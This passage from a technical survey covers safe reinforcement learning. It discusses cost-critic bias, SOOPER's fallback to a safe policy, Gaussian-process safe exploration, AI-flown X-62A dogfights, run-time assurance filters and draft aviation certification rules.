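Benchmark costs are also crude measures of damage. In Safety Gym, one step of brushing against a vase has the same default cost as one step of driving into a pillar. *CRAX* (2026), a newer and faster benchmark, includes costs that grow as the robot moves deeper into a forbidden area or rises further above a height limit.

### Underestimated costs

Many of these algorithms use a cost critic, a neural network that predicts the future cost of an action. Gao and colleagues identify a bias in these predictions as a key reason for violations during training. When the agent is over its limit, it looks for actions with low predicted costs, and some of those predictions are underestimates.

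Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 8 or 12. Each estimate is right on average, but the lower of the two is 8 in three cases out of four, so its average is 9. With five such actions, the average of the lowest estimate falls to about 8.1. The critic then uses these low values to estimate the cost of earlier states, so the error spreads backwards.

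Gao and colleagues measured the bias by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost of 1,000 actual episodes. Both CPO and the PID-controlled penalty consistently underestimated the cost during training. Underestimating the cost draws the agent toward dangerous actions, whereas overestimating it mostly makes the agent avoid an action.

The MICE method stores unsafe states that the agent has recently visited. It adds an extra cost to new states that resemble them, and reduces this extra cost if the critic starts to overestimate costs. The experiments covered four navigation tasks and four tasks with a speed limit, with six training runs each. MICE reduced violations and earned rewards similar to or better than those of the other methods. In the speed-limit tasks, its average cost stayed below the limit throughout training.

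More caution alone does not explain the improvement. When Gao and colleagues instead added a fixed amount to the cost estimate, the reward fell, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3. Using the higher of two critics' predictions reduced the bias but did not remove it.

MICE improves the theoretical guarantees less than the experimental results. It subtracts the expected total of the extra cost from CPO's worst-case bound. With the settings above, this total would have to exceed 1,300 for the bound to rule anything out, and the method makes the extra cost fade to zero over time. A separate proof that the cost estimates become correct assumes a finite MDP and a table of values instead of a neural network. The memory also starts empty, so the agent has to enter unsafe states before it can learn to avoid similar ones. For driving, where such experience is too dangerous, Gao and colleagues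 suggest filling the memory from existing data.

Liu and colleagues correct the critic more simply. They compare its average prediction with the average cost of recent episodes and shift all its predictions by the difference. They call this a heuristic because the two averages cover different states. If the critic underestimates cost near obstacles and overestimates it elsewhere, the errors can cancel in the average, so the shift leaves the underestimates near obstacles uncorrected.

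### Scale without a model

The main advantage of these methods is that they work when nobody can write down the dynamics. The engineer supplies only a cost signal and a limit. The humanoid in Achiam and colleagues' experiments has 102 state variables, far too many for exact safety filters. The algorithms can also learn from camera images.

A limit on average cost is enough when small amounts of cost are acceptable and add up gradually, as with wear, energy use or discomfort. It is also useful for training in a simulator, though Ji and colleagues caution that results from their simulated tasks may not carry over to complex real applications. For events that must never happen, an engineer can add a shield, but this again requires a safety model. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* notes that scalable methods typically fail to keep the agent safe while it learns, and its own guarantee of safety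 throughout training depends on starting with a safe policy.

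## Learning unknown dynamics from a policy known to be safe

Engineers who lack a trustworthy model of a robot often have a policy that operates it safely but slowly. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, an algorithm that learns a better policy on the real machine and returns control to the old policy whenever the next action might exceed the safety budget. Like the methods of the previous section, SOOPER limits expected cost, but its limit holds, with high probability, in every training episode. This guarantee depends on bounds on a learned model's error, which come from earlier research on Gaussian processes.

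### Exploring outwards from a safe start

SafeOpt, a 2015 algorithm, tunes a controller's settings. It starts with a few safe settings and tries another only if a statistical model predicts with high confidence that it is also safe. The model is a Gaussian process, which fits a function to noisy measurements and gives a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) at every point x. The uncertainty grows with distance from past measurements, at a rate that depends on a function called the kernel. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that SafeOpt relies on bounds of the form μ(x) ± βσ(x), which must contain the true function everywhere at once.

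SafeOpt can switch directly from one setting to any other, but a robot has to travel between states. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) applies SafeOpt's idea to a simulated Mars rover that may be damaged on slopes steeper than 30 degrees. The rover enters a new place only if it can get there and back safely. Without a safe way back, it could get stuck where every action is unsafe.

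Safe exploration alone does not collect much reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Wachi and Sui (2020) tested the 2016 method on Mars terrain and found that it collected 34 per cent of the reward available to an agent that knew the map. Their algorithm, which also optimizes for reward, collected more.

*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) extended the approach to continuous states. The agent starts with a policy that has a small region of attraction, the set of states from which the policy brings the machine back to its target. It takes measurements inside this region, improves its model and computes a policy with a larger region. The method divides the state space into cells, and Wendl and colleagues point out that it needs someone to reset the machine after every step.

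*ActSafe*, by As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), is optimistic about the unknown dynamics when it explores and pessimistic about the safety constraints. One version scales to learning from camera images. But ActSafe ignores reward while it explores and only afterward learns the task, so it may perform poorly during exploration. SOOPER combines the two phases.

### The parts of SOOPER

The starting policy must keep the expected cost within the limit d under every model that engineers consider plausible before training. It can come from recorded data, or from a simulator with a bound on how far it can differ from reality. For most of the simulated tests, the policy was trained on randomly varied simulators, with a cost added wherever the simulators' predictions disagreed.

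**The model.** The next state is f(s, a) plus random noise, where f is unknown. After n episodes, the model predicts μₙ(s, a) with uncertainty σₙ(s, a). A function f is plausible if

|f(s, a) − μₙ(s, a)| ≤ βₙσₙ(s, a)

for every state and action. The model is calibrated if the true f satisfies this in every episode with probability at least 1 − δ.

**Optimism about reward.** The agent trains its new policy in simulated runs of the learned model, with a bonus proportional to σₙ that draws it towards behaviour whose outcome is uncertain. The bonus also helps enlarge the set of policies that the agent can show to be safe.

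**Pessimism about cost.** For each action a in state s, SOOPER computes a pessimistic estimate, Q(s, a), of the expected cost of taking a once and then following the starting policy. It uses the predicted dynamics μₙ and adds a cost proportional to σₙ at every step, because finding the worst plausible model would be intractable.

**The fallback rule.** On the real machine, the agent may carry out its proposed action at step t only if

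c + γᵗQ(s, a) < d,

where c is the discounted cost of the episode so far. Otherwise the starting policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

Suppose the car from the first section approaches the wall at 20 m/s, and its starting policy brakes fully at 60 metres. The agent knows only that the brakes deliver between 4 and 6 m/s², and the limit allows no crashes. It may coast to 52 metres, because even at 4 m/s² the starting policy could still stop the car after one more cycle. If measurements narrow the range to between 4.9 and 5.1 m/s², the agent may coast to about 43 metres. This method resembles a filter with a backup policy, except that the model improves during training and the rule tracks a cost budget.

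A simulated run ends as soon as the rule would hand over control. Its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of the further reward the starting policy would get, so the agent benefits from finding better behaviour that doesn't trigger the rule. In experiments without this early stopping, the agent kept incurring high costs on a pole-balancing task and a simulated race car.

### The safety and regret theorems

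The safety theorem has five assumptions:

- The noise at each step is independent and Gaussian, with mean zero and constant variance.
- The dynamics, reward and cost are Lipschitz continuous, which means that they change no faster than a fixed rate. The engineers know these rates.
- Each component of f belongs to the space of functions associated with the kernel, and its norm in that space is at most a known constant B. The norm measures how complicated the function is relative to the kernel. The kernel itself is bounded.
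- The starting policy adds some Gaussian randomness to its actions, truncated to the permitted range. It meets the cost limit under every initially plausible model, and from every state its expected cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The model is calibrated in every episode.

The analysis also assumes that the reward and cost functions are known and bounded. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost is at most d in every episode. Wendl and colleagues outline an extension to learned reward and cost functions, which must satisfy a similar condition on their norms.

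The proof is by induction. At each step, the cost so far plus the pessimistic cost of handing over to the starting policy is below the budget d. If the next proposed action passes the test, this remains true. If it fails, the starting policy takes over and finishes the episode within the budget, because the previous test already accounted for the cost of handing over at this step.

The second theorem concerns regret, the reward the agent loses during training compared with the best safe policy. Over N episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total regret is at most of order

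Γ^(7/2)·√N,

where Γ is the information gain, a measure of how much the model can still learn from that much data. The average regret per episode tends to zero if Γ grows more slowly than about N^(1/7), as it does for very smooth kernels. This theorem also requires the best policy to stay strictly below the cost limit and to have a bounded action density. If the starting policy costs more than the best policy in some states, SOOPER may converge only to the best policy it can safely reach.

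The regret bound is useful mainly for very long training. Even if Γ were only 10 and the constant factor were 1, Γ^(7/2)/√N would not fall below 1 until ten million episodes. The actual constant can be enormous, because one factor in it grows exponentially as the starting policy becomes less random. For two actions ranging from −1 to 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, this factor is at least 3.5 million, and the bound contains its square. The evidence that SOOPER learns quickly therefore comes from experiments.

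### Simulated tasks and a real race car

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER with several kinds of starting policy, using five training runs per experiment:

| Task | Origin of the starting policy | Result with SOOPER |
|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | Simulator with different dynamics | Cost within the limit; reward at least on par with every rival that also met it |
| Swinging up a pole, from 64 × 64 pixel images | Images from a simulator with different dynamics | Cost within the limit; near-optimal reward |
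| Simulated robot navigating to a goal | Two million recorded steps | Cost within the limit; higher reward than all rivals |
| Real race car | Simulator | Cost within the limit; about twice the starting policy's reward |
| Real race car | 25,000 recorded steps | Cost within the limit; reward improved |

The baselines included two standard solvers for the constrained MDP and an algorithm that, like SOOPER, falls back on a backup policy. In a separate test, the starting policy also sped up learning. When the researchers halved the size of the goal in a navigation task, agents that learned from scratch failed to converge within 200 episodes. An agent that began with a trained policy and used braking as its backup stayed within the limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

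The real car is a small remote-controlled vehicle that receives 60 commands a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. Delays in its motors and in the motion-tracking system make it hard to control. Learning on such a machine without exceeding the limit is impressive, and many theoretically sound methods never achieve it. But the cost of touching a tyre depends on the car's kinetic energy, and the limit applies to an average, so the car may still have hit something. The simulated costs are also averages, each over 128 runs of the policy, so a few very bad runs might not show up in them.

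### Three alternatives from 2026

These methods differ from SOOPER in what they take as known:

| Method | Unknown to the agent | Required in advance | Safety during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOOPER | Dynamics | Safe starting policy, B, Lipschitz constants | Bound on expected discounted cost in every episode |
| Sampling-based safe RL | Dynamics | Existence of a policy that is safe with a margin, B | Bound on expected total cost in every episode |
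| CoLSafe-MDP | Reward and which states are safe | Transitions, safe starting states, Lipschitz constant | Every visited state is safe |
| Safe-support Q-learning | Dynamics | Policy or data that stays in the safe set | Assumed |

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Vignola, Lee and colleagues, replaces SOOPER's cost penalty with a finite number of sampled models. The agent draws M functions from the Gaussian process and clips them to the error bounds as data arrive. It then searches for the policy with the highest predicted reward whose expected cost is below the limit d by a fixed margin in every sampled model. If one of the samples is within ζ of the true dynamics, the margin covers the remaining difference. The policy must also visit sufficiently uncertain states, and training ends when no safe policy can reach such states. The expected cost stays within the limit in every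 episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

The proof needs

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−m(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

samples, where m is the number of state variables and φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks. For m = 4, B = 2 and δ = 0.05, this is about 9,000 even if φ is zero. It rises to about 200 million for B = 3, and to 80 billion for B = 2 and 12 state variables. Vignola and colleagues concede that the number can be large but found far fewer samples sufficient in practice.

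Their experiments do show that several models are better than one. On two simulated tasks, the agent stayed within the limit throughout, but a version that checked only the average model exceeded it on both. In three training runs on a real race car, the method kept the cost within the limit while improving the reward, and a version that used only the average cost estimate had higher costs.

*Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents CoLSafe-MDP, an algorithm for machines with little computing power. It again addresses the Mars rover's problem, in which the rover knows where each move leads but has to learn which places are safe. CoLSafe-MDP averages measurements from nearby cells instead of using a Gaussian process, whose computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Its time per update stays constant.

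On the rover's map, the steepest permitted slope is 29 degrees, a gradient of 0.55, and the algorithm assumes that the gradient changes by at most L = 0.08 per cell. With the published settings, a single measurement of zero gradient has an error bound of about 0.35, so the true gradient is at least 0.20 below the limit. That margin is enough to certify cells up to two away as safe. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe cell. This guarantee is stronger than a limit on average cost, but it requires known transitions.

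In the Mars test, CoLSafe-MDP took 0.8 seconds of computing time to explore and had no violations, while Wachi and Sui's algorithm took 10.7 seconds and had one. The reported number of certified safe states was 1,979 for CoLSafe-MDP and 674 for the older algorithm. The first figure is puzzling because the map has only 1,600 cells, a sixth of them unsafe. Murali and colleagues also reused the value of L from their artificial map. If the real terrain goes from flat to 29 degrees in fewer than seven cells, as a crater wall might, the proof does not apply to it.

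Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, avoid unsafe exploration by never letting the new policy collect data. All data come from a behaviour policy π_b, which can be a hand-designed controller with added randomness, or from a dataset without unsafe states. After training, the new policy chooses actions with probabilities proportional to

π_b(a | s)·exp(Q(s, a)/λ),

where Q is the learned value and λ sets how closely the policy follows π_b. The method first mixes a small uniform probability into π_b so that no action has probability zero. With four actions and a one per cent mixture, an action that π_b never takes gets a probability of 0.0025. If the agent overestimates its value by 6λ relative to the others, the new policy chooses it about half the time.

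Lim and colleagues prove that the learning equation has a unique solution, but not that the resulting policy is safe. On a small grid and a pole-balancing task, their method learned reliably from a hand-designed controller. With continuous actions and a behaviour policy estimated from data, it was overcautious and performed poorly.

### Constants that engineers rarely know

The constant B in the first two methods is the central difficulty. Fiedler and colleagues examined the same assumption in SafeOpt and its successors, whose error bounds also depend on the norm of an unknown function. They accept that the function usually belongs to the required space, but argue that ordinary engineering knowledge gives no way to bound its norm. The norm isn't listed on a data sheet, as the maximum force of a brake may be. In their experiments, setting the bound too low led to significant safety violations.

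The constant directly affects how far the agent trusts its model. In the analysis by Vignola and colleagues, the multiplier is

β = B + √(2(Γ + 1 + ln(m/δ))).

With B = 1, Γ = 10, m = 4 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier β is about 6.5. If the true norm is 5, β should be 10.5, so the agent's bounds are too narrow.

Most implementations of SafeOpt avoid this calculation, usually by setting β to 2 or another constant, according to *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025). For a Gaussian variable, two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of cases at a single point, but the safety proof needs bounds that hold at all points and times together. Fiedler and colleagues found clear violations of the bounds even in fairly easy test problems.

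They offer two remedies. One computes β from the data with a newer formula, which often gives bounds only slightly wider than the usual constants. This restores the guarantee if B is correct. The other, LoSBO, needs no B for safety. It uses a known Lipschitz constant L and a known maximum measurement error E, and tries a setting x′ only if an earlier measurement y at x satisfies

y − E − L·|x − x′| ≥ h,

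where h is the lowest acceptable performance. For example, if a controller gain of 2 scores 10, with E = 1, L = 4 and h = 7, gains up to 2.5 are safe. Errors in the Gaussian process can then slow the search but cannot make it unsafe. In tests on artificial functions, LoSBO was safe and compared well with the other SafeOpt methods.

This is a good answer for tuning a few settings, because engineers can estimate L from physics or a detailed simulator, though their estimate can still be wrong. The answer doesn't transfer easily to unknown dynamics, where errors compound from step to step. If each step can magnify an error by 10 per cent, 100 steps can magnify it almost 14,000 times. SOOPER assumes that the Lipschitz constants and B are known, so the criticism applies to it too.

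### Neural ensembles in place of the analysed model

For complex machines, SOOPER and sampling-based safe RL replace the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained to predict the same thing. Both methods treat an outcome as uncertain where the networks' predictions differ. But the networks can make similar wrong predictions, especially where they have no data, and no theorem guarantees that the true dynamics lie within the spread of their predictions.

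The practical version of SOOPER also makes the weight of the uncertainty penalty adjustable. The weight required by the proof would usually prevent learning. With γ = 0.99, four state variables, β = 2, a noise level of 0.1, and costs and kernel values of at most 1, that weight is 5,940. The true discounted cost cannot exceed 100, but an uncertainty of only 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the estimated cost, so the starting policy would take over immediately.

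Wendl and colleagues reply that the ensembles gave reliable uncertainty estimates in their experiments, and they point to methods for recalibrating such estimates with data. They also tested SOOPER under conditions that the theorem does not cover. Adding random errors of up to 0.25 to actions ranging from −1 to 1 did not make it exceed the cost limit or perform worse. When started from three policies that differed in how cautious they were, SOOPER stayed within the limit and reached the same high reward each time. Raising the penalty made it more reliably safe but modestly reduced its reward.

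These replies make a convincing case for SOOPER as an engineering method, but they do not restore the proof. Recalibration checks the model against data the agent has collected, and exploration takes the agent to states those data don't cover. A cautious starting policy provides much of the practical protection, but the agent still needs an accurate enough model to decide when to hand control to that policy.

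### What a 95 per cent guarantee permits

With δ = 0.05, the probability that the error bounds fail during a training run is at most 5 per cent. This limit covers all episodes of the run together, so it does not grow with the length of training. If the bounds do fail, the theorem does not limit the damage, which could include many crashes. If 20 robots each train once, independently, the chance that the bounds fail for at least one can be as high as 64 per cent.

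Accidents can also happen in the other 19 runs, because SOOPER limits only their expected cost. If each crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, 1,000 episodes may contain ten crashes on average, or more if they happen late, when discounting reduces their cost. With γ = 0.99, a robot that behaves safely for 500 steps and then spends 100 steps in a forbidden area has a discounted cost of about 0.4. CoLSafe-MDP gives a stricter guarantee that, with 95 per cent probability, the whole run contains no unsafe state.

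In the earlier example, increasing the confidence by lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million raises β only from 6.5 to 8.2. But δ does not include the chance that the engineers chose the wrong B, or that a neural ensemble failed to predict a danger.

Experiments could test the complete system, including these errors. But by the rule of thumb in the first section, engineers would need about 60 training runs without a breach to show that at least 95 per cent of runs stay within the limit. Each of SOOPER's two race-car experiments had five runs, and the sampling-based method's had three.

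## An AI-flown fighter jet and the rules for certifying aircraft software

A learning error that a small race car would survive could destroy a fighter jet with people on board. In December 2022, machine-learning agents began to fly the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a programme of the US Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency. Within a year, the agents were flying mock dogfights against human pilots.

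### From simulated to real dogfights

ACE started with simulated F-16s, and its agents won all five of their simulated fights against human pilots. But according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024), the agents had not yet learned to follow safety rules, including those that keep a pilot from breaking the jet. Damage to a simulated jet has no real consequences, so an agent rewarded only for winning has no incentive to avoid it. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), written by an Air Force test pilot, notes that ACE training can take years.

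Four teams, from the companies EpiSci, PhysicsAI and Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, put different algorithms on the X-62A for the first real flights. DARPA (2023) reports that the programme skipped a planned phase with smaller aircraft, which saved a year or more. Edwards Air Force Base, where the jet flies, reports 21 test flights and over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. That is an average of almost 5,000 lines per flight, so evidence about the software on one flight did not automatically apply to the next.

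The dogfights took place over two weeks in September 2023. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet (610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in 1.1 seconds, so a safety pilot had to recognise a bad pass well before the jets were that close.

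The safety pilots on board could disengage the agent independently. Machine learning had long been prohibited in this role because of the high risk and the lack of such independent control, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. The pilots never had to disengage the agent during the dogfights. The jet never violated human norms for safe flight, according to a DARPA video cited by Breaking Defense (2024).

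This is a big improvement on agents that ignored the jet's structural limits, and it shows that learned behaviour can transfer from a simulator to a real fighter. It is much weaker evidence of how often an agent would fail. Even if all 21 flights had tested the same software under the same conditions without a takeover, the true takeover rate could be as high as 13 per cent per flight at 95 per cent confidence.

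### Flights since the dogfights

In May 2024, an AI agent flew Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while pursuing a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). Kendall's jet, VISTA, still had important limitations as a testbed. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), its flights did not include real-world sensors, uncooperative opponents or missions other than air combat.

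The Air Force has since worked on the first of these. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) describes tests in which agents used data from an infrared sensor to intercept airborne targets 27 times in eight flights. A second series tested how well the jet's software accepts components from different developers. *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test* (Bennet, 2026) reports that in both programmes the X-62A followed AI commands within limits its users set.

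In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was also flying an F-16 from the operational fleet, converted under the VENOM programme, with a human supervising. The X-62A, which still carries safety pilots, is getting a better radar and more computing power. The Air Force had planned to choose three research scenarios for the aircraft's flights in fiscal years 2027 and 2028 but received more than 30 proposals, according to InternetUA's *Американський винищувач із ШІ готують до нових випробувань* (2026).

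### Run-time assurance

In run-time assurance, software does the job of the safety pilot. A monitor watches the main controller, and a simpler, verified controller takes over when the main one gets too close to a limit. This is the aviation version of a shield with a backup policy. Automatic ground-collision avoidance in fighters already works this way. When the system predicts that the jet will hit the ground, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

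A sudden switch to a backup manoeuvre can ruin the mission and disturb the pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, therefore blend the two controllers' commands. Their system, Guardrails, repeats three steps:

1. Simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state. Let h be the smallest margin to any limit along the way, counting also whether the manoeuvre ends in a state known to be safe.
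2. Compute the backup's share of control, λ = e^(−βh), where β is a positive constant. If h is zero or negative, λ is 1.
3. Send the aircraft the command (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command.

When βh is 3, the backup has 5 per cent of the control. At 0.7 it has about half, and at the edge of the safe region it has full control. Since the backup manoeuvre keeps the aircraft inside that region, the aircraft cannot leave it under the blended controller either. The method does not solve an optimisation problem in flight, which helps it work with a model of eight state variables.

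The backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn, which can lead away from a forbidden area without changing altitude. For speed V, bank angle φ and gravitational acceleration g, the radius of the turn is

R = V² / (g·tan φ).

At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the turn radius is about 2.4 kilometres, and the crew feels twice its normal weight, or 2 g. At 75 degrees the radius shrinks to 1.1 kilometres, but the load rises to 3.9 g. A jet flying straight at the boundary needs at least one radius of room to turn, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn. As with the car's brakes, a weaker backup manoeuvre makes the filter intervene earlier.

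### Testing the filter on the X-62A

In September 2024, Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A in 14 scenarios over five flights. A human pilot tried to break the limits on altitude, position and load. Guardrails kept the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet and out of the forbidden area, even when the pilot rolled hard towards it. In the altitude test, the pilot always kept some control.

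The load limits were 0.2 and 4 g, and the jet exceeded them by fractions of a g. This cannot happen in the model, where the load approaches the commanded value smoothly without overshooting, but real actuators are more complicated. The overshoots were harmless, since an F-16 can withstand far more than 4 g, and the paper suggests removing them with a safety margin or a better actuator model. They still show that a real aircraft can violate a limit that provably holds in its model.

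The model also treats the jet as a point, leaves out wind and does not track changes in airspeed. Maximum lift grows with the square of airspeed, so a jet that can pull at most 4 g at one speed can pull only 1 g at half that speed, which is too little for any level turn. The jet lost speed rapidly in some of the tests, and Singletary and colleagues propose limits on pitch and angle of attack to prevent this.

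These flights tested the filter with a human pilot instead of a learned agent. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined run-time assurance with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, but only in simulation. The network held altitude, heading and speed, and the filter overrode it to avoid another aircraft. The simulation was more detailed than the model the filter used and included data from real X-62A flights. Together, the two studies make it plausible that such a filter would work with a learned agent on the real jet, but neither tested this in flight.

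### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

The X-62A is an experimental military aircraft, and passenger aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. For large passenger aeroplanes, the usual target is that each type of catastrophic system failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. This figure comes from a rough calculation. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided this risk equally among them.

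Testing cannot show that a system meets this target. By the rule of thumb in the first section, ruling out a rate of p failures per hour takes about 3/p hours without a failure, because at that rate the chance of flying so long without one is e^(−3), or about 5 per cent. For p = 10⁻⁹, that means three billion hours, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying ten hours a day, about 820 years. Any significant change to the software would restart the count, and the X-62A team changed its software by thousands of lines per flight.

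Engineers reach such low figures by combining parts. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This works for failures caused by wear, but two computers running the same software can make the same mistake at the same moment. Aviation standards therefore assign software a design assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do, rather than requiring a measured failure rate. Higher levels require more rigorous development and checking.

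Traceability is a central part of that work. Engineers derive detailed requirements from the aircraft's overall requirements and show that each part of the software implements one of them. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that learning breaks this link between requirements and software. A neural network may have thousands of weights used in simple arithmetic, and no engineer can trace an individual weight back to a requirement. Conventional safety analysis also requires engineers to list the ways a system can fail, which is hard to do for such a network.

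### Rules that are still drafts

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the FAA, and the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are developing ways to replace the missing evidence. SAE and EUROCAE have had a joint committee working on machine learning since 2019. By early December 2026, none of these organizations had a finished standard for certifying a reinforcement-learned flight controller.

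| Text | Status | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024 as guidance | Not yet addressed |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Published in June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | Included |
| EASA rulemaking proposal NPA 2025-07 | Published in November 2025; comments closed in March 2026 | To be added later |
| FAA roadmap, first version | Published in July 2024 as a plan for developing methods | No separate method; a policy trained beforehand counts as "learned AI" |
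| EUROCAE ED-324, also called SAE ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Separate gap analysis due in June 2027 |

EASA's concept paper explores ideas that may later become rules. Its proposed Issue 03 (EASA, 2026) extends the paper to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. The narrower rulemaking proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it is limited to supervised and unsupervised learning for now. EASA had not yet responded to the comments in September 2026, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal is to apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

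The industry standard is also late. The committee's August 2025 slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target of June 2026, but EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, now gives the end of the year. The analysis of reinforcement learning is a separate report due six months after the standard, so the first edition will probably offer little help with controllers like those on the X-62A.

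The FAA distinguishes between learned AI, which no longer changes in operation, and learning AI, which continues to change. Engineers can check a learned system before it enters service and each new version before installing it. A system that keeps learning would need safety assurance built into the learning process, and possibly new regulations. In 2024 the FAA gave this work lower priority and expected it to remain in early research for more than three years. It considered internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems possible in three to five years.

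### Evidence on data, requirements and the operating domain

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the questions an authority should ask an applicant. Some of them are hard to answer when the controller was trained by reinforcement learning.

Applicants have to explain how they selected, labelled and protected their datasets and why these are representative. A reinforcement-learning agent generates most of its data by acting in a simulator. These data depend on both the simulator and the agent's changing policy, so the applicant also has to show that the simulator is realistic enough and that training covered the situations the aircraft will meet.

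The requirements must describe the intended function, and the applicant has to verify that the model fulfils it, stays robust when conditions vary and generalises to new inputs. A reward function cannot replace such requirements, since it only ranks behaviour. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), EASA's objectives include quantified bounds on generalisation and verification against a formal specification.

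The operating domain is the set of conditions under which the system may be used, such as ranges of speed, altitude and weather. Evidence has to cover normal, abnormal and extreme cases within it. This is another reason testing is not enough, because no finite set of tests covers every combination of inputs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites formal proofs as a response, including those produced with the solver Reluplex, which researchers used to prove ten properties of early neural networks for the collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu.

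Defining the domain is difficult. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA's approach depends on these definitions but gives developers no further guidance on writing them. The paper proposes a framework to provide that guidance. For a dogfighting agent, the domain would have to include the behaviour of an opponent who is trying to do something unexpected.

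EASA also asks for in-service monitoring and configuration control, which means tracking exactly which version is in use. A policy that updates itself in flight makes this tracking much harder, because the version changes between takeoff and landing.

### Can a verified fallback make an unverified learner safe?

Run-time assurance seems to avoid most of these problems. Engineers verify a small monitor and a simple fallback once, and can then change the learned controller as often as they like. Singletary and colleagues expect their filter to let engineers test and deploy new algorithms "without additional safety risks".

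With a fallback, the learned controller can also be fairly unreliable, because the strict demands apply only to the fallback. Suppose the fallback has to take over once in 100 flight hours and fails in one takeover out of ten million. A catastrophe then happens once in a billion hours. Showing the fallback's reliability by testing alone would still take about 30 million successful takeovers, so engineers would need a proof, along with conventional evidence about the hardware.

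But this calculation depends on how often the learner needs rescuing. If it flies along the edge of the safe region and needs ten rescues an hour, the fallback must fail no more than once in ten billion rescues. A learner that trained with the filter may well fly this way, because it earns reward by using all the freedom the filter allows. The drone in the section on shields illustrates the risk, since after training with its filter it had no safe test flights when the filter was removed.

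The two failures may also have a common cause. If a faulty altimeter reads 500 feet too high, the learned controller flies too low, and the monitor, which uses the same reading, does not intervene. A separate altimeter for the monitor would help, but both controllers could still share a power supply or be designed around the same mistaken assumption about the aircraft. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) applies a hazard analysis method that covers dangerous interactions between parts as well as failures of single parts.

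The FAA lists run-time assurance as a research topic and asks whether the evaluation model is correct, why the fallback is not the main system if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee.

The second question has a good answer on the X-62A. A level turn keeps the jet out of forbidden airspace, but it cannot win a dogfight or reach a destination. The main controller performs the task, and the fallback only has to end a dangerous situation. The answer is weaker for tasks without a simple escape. Shortly before touchdown, for example, a safe fallback has to handle wind, low speed and the nearby ground, so it may be almost as complex as the controller it replaces.

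The other two questions are harder. Guardrails' theorem assumes that the backup manoeuvre leads to states in which the jet can stay safe indefinitely. With one straight boundary, flying away from it is enough. If there are boundaries on all sides, a jet that flies straight after its turn will eventually reach another one, so it needs a different final manoeuvre, such as circling. The turn could also cross another aircraft's path, which the tested version did not check for. Each new danger requires another limit in the monitor and a manoeuvre that respects all the limits together.

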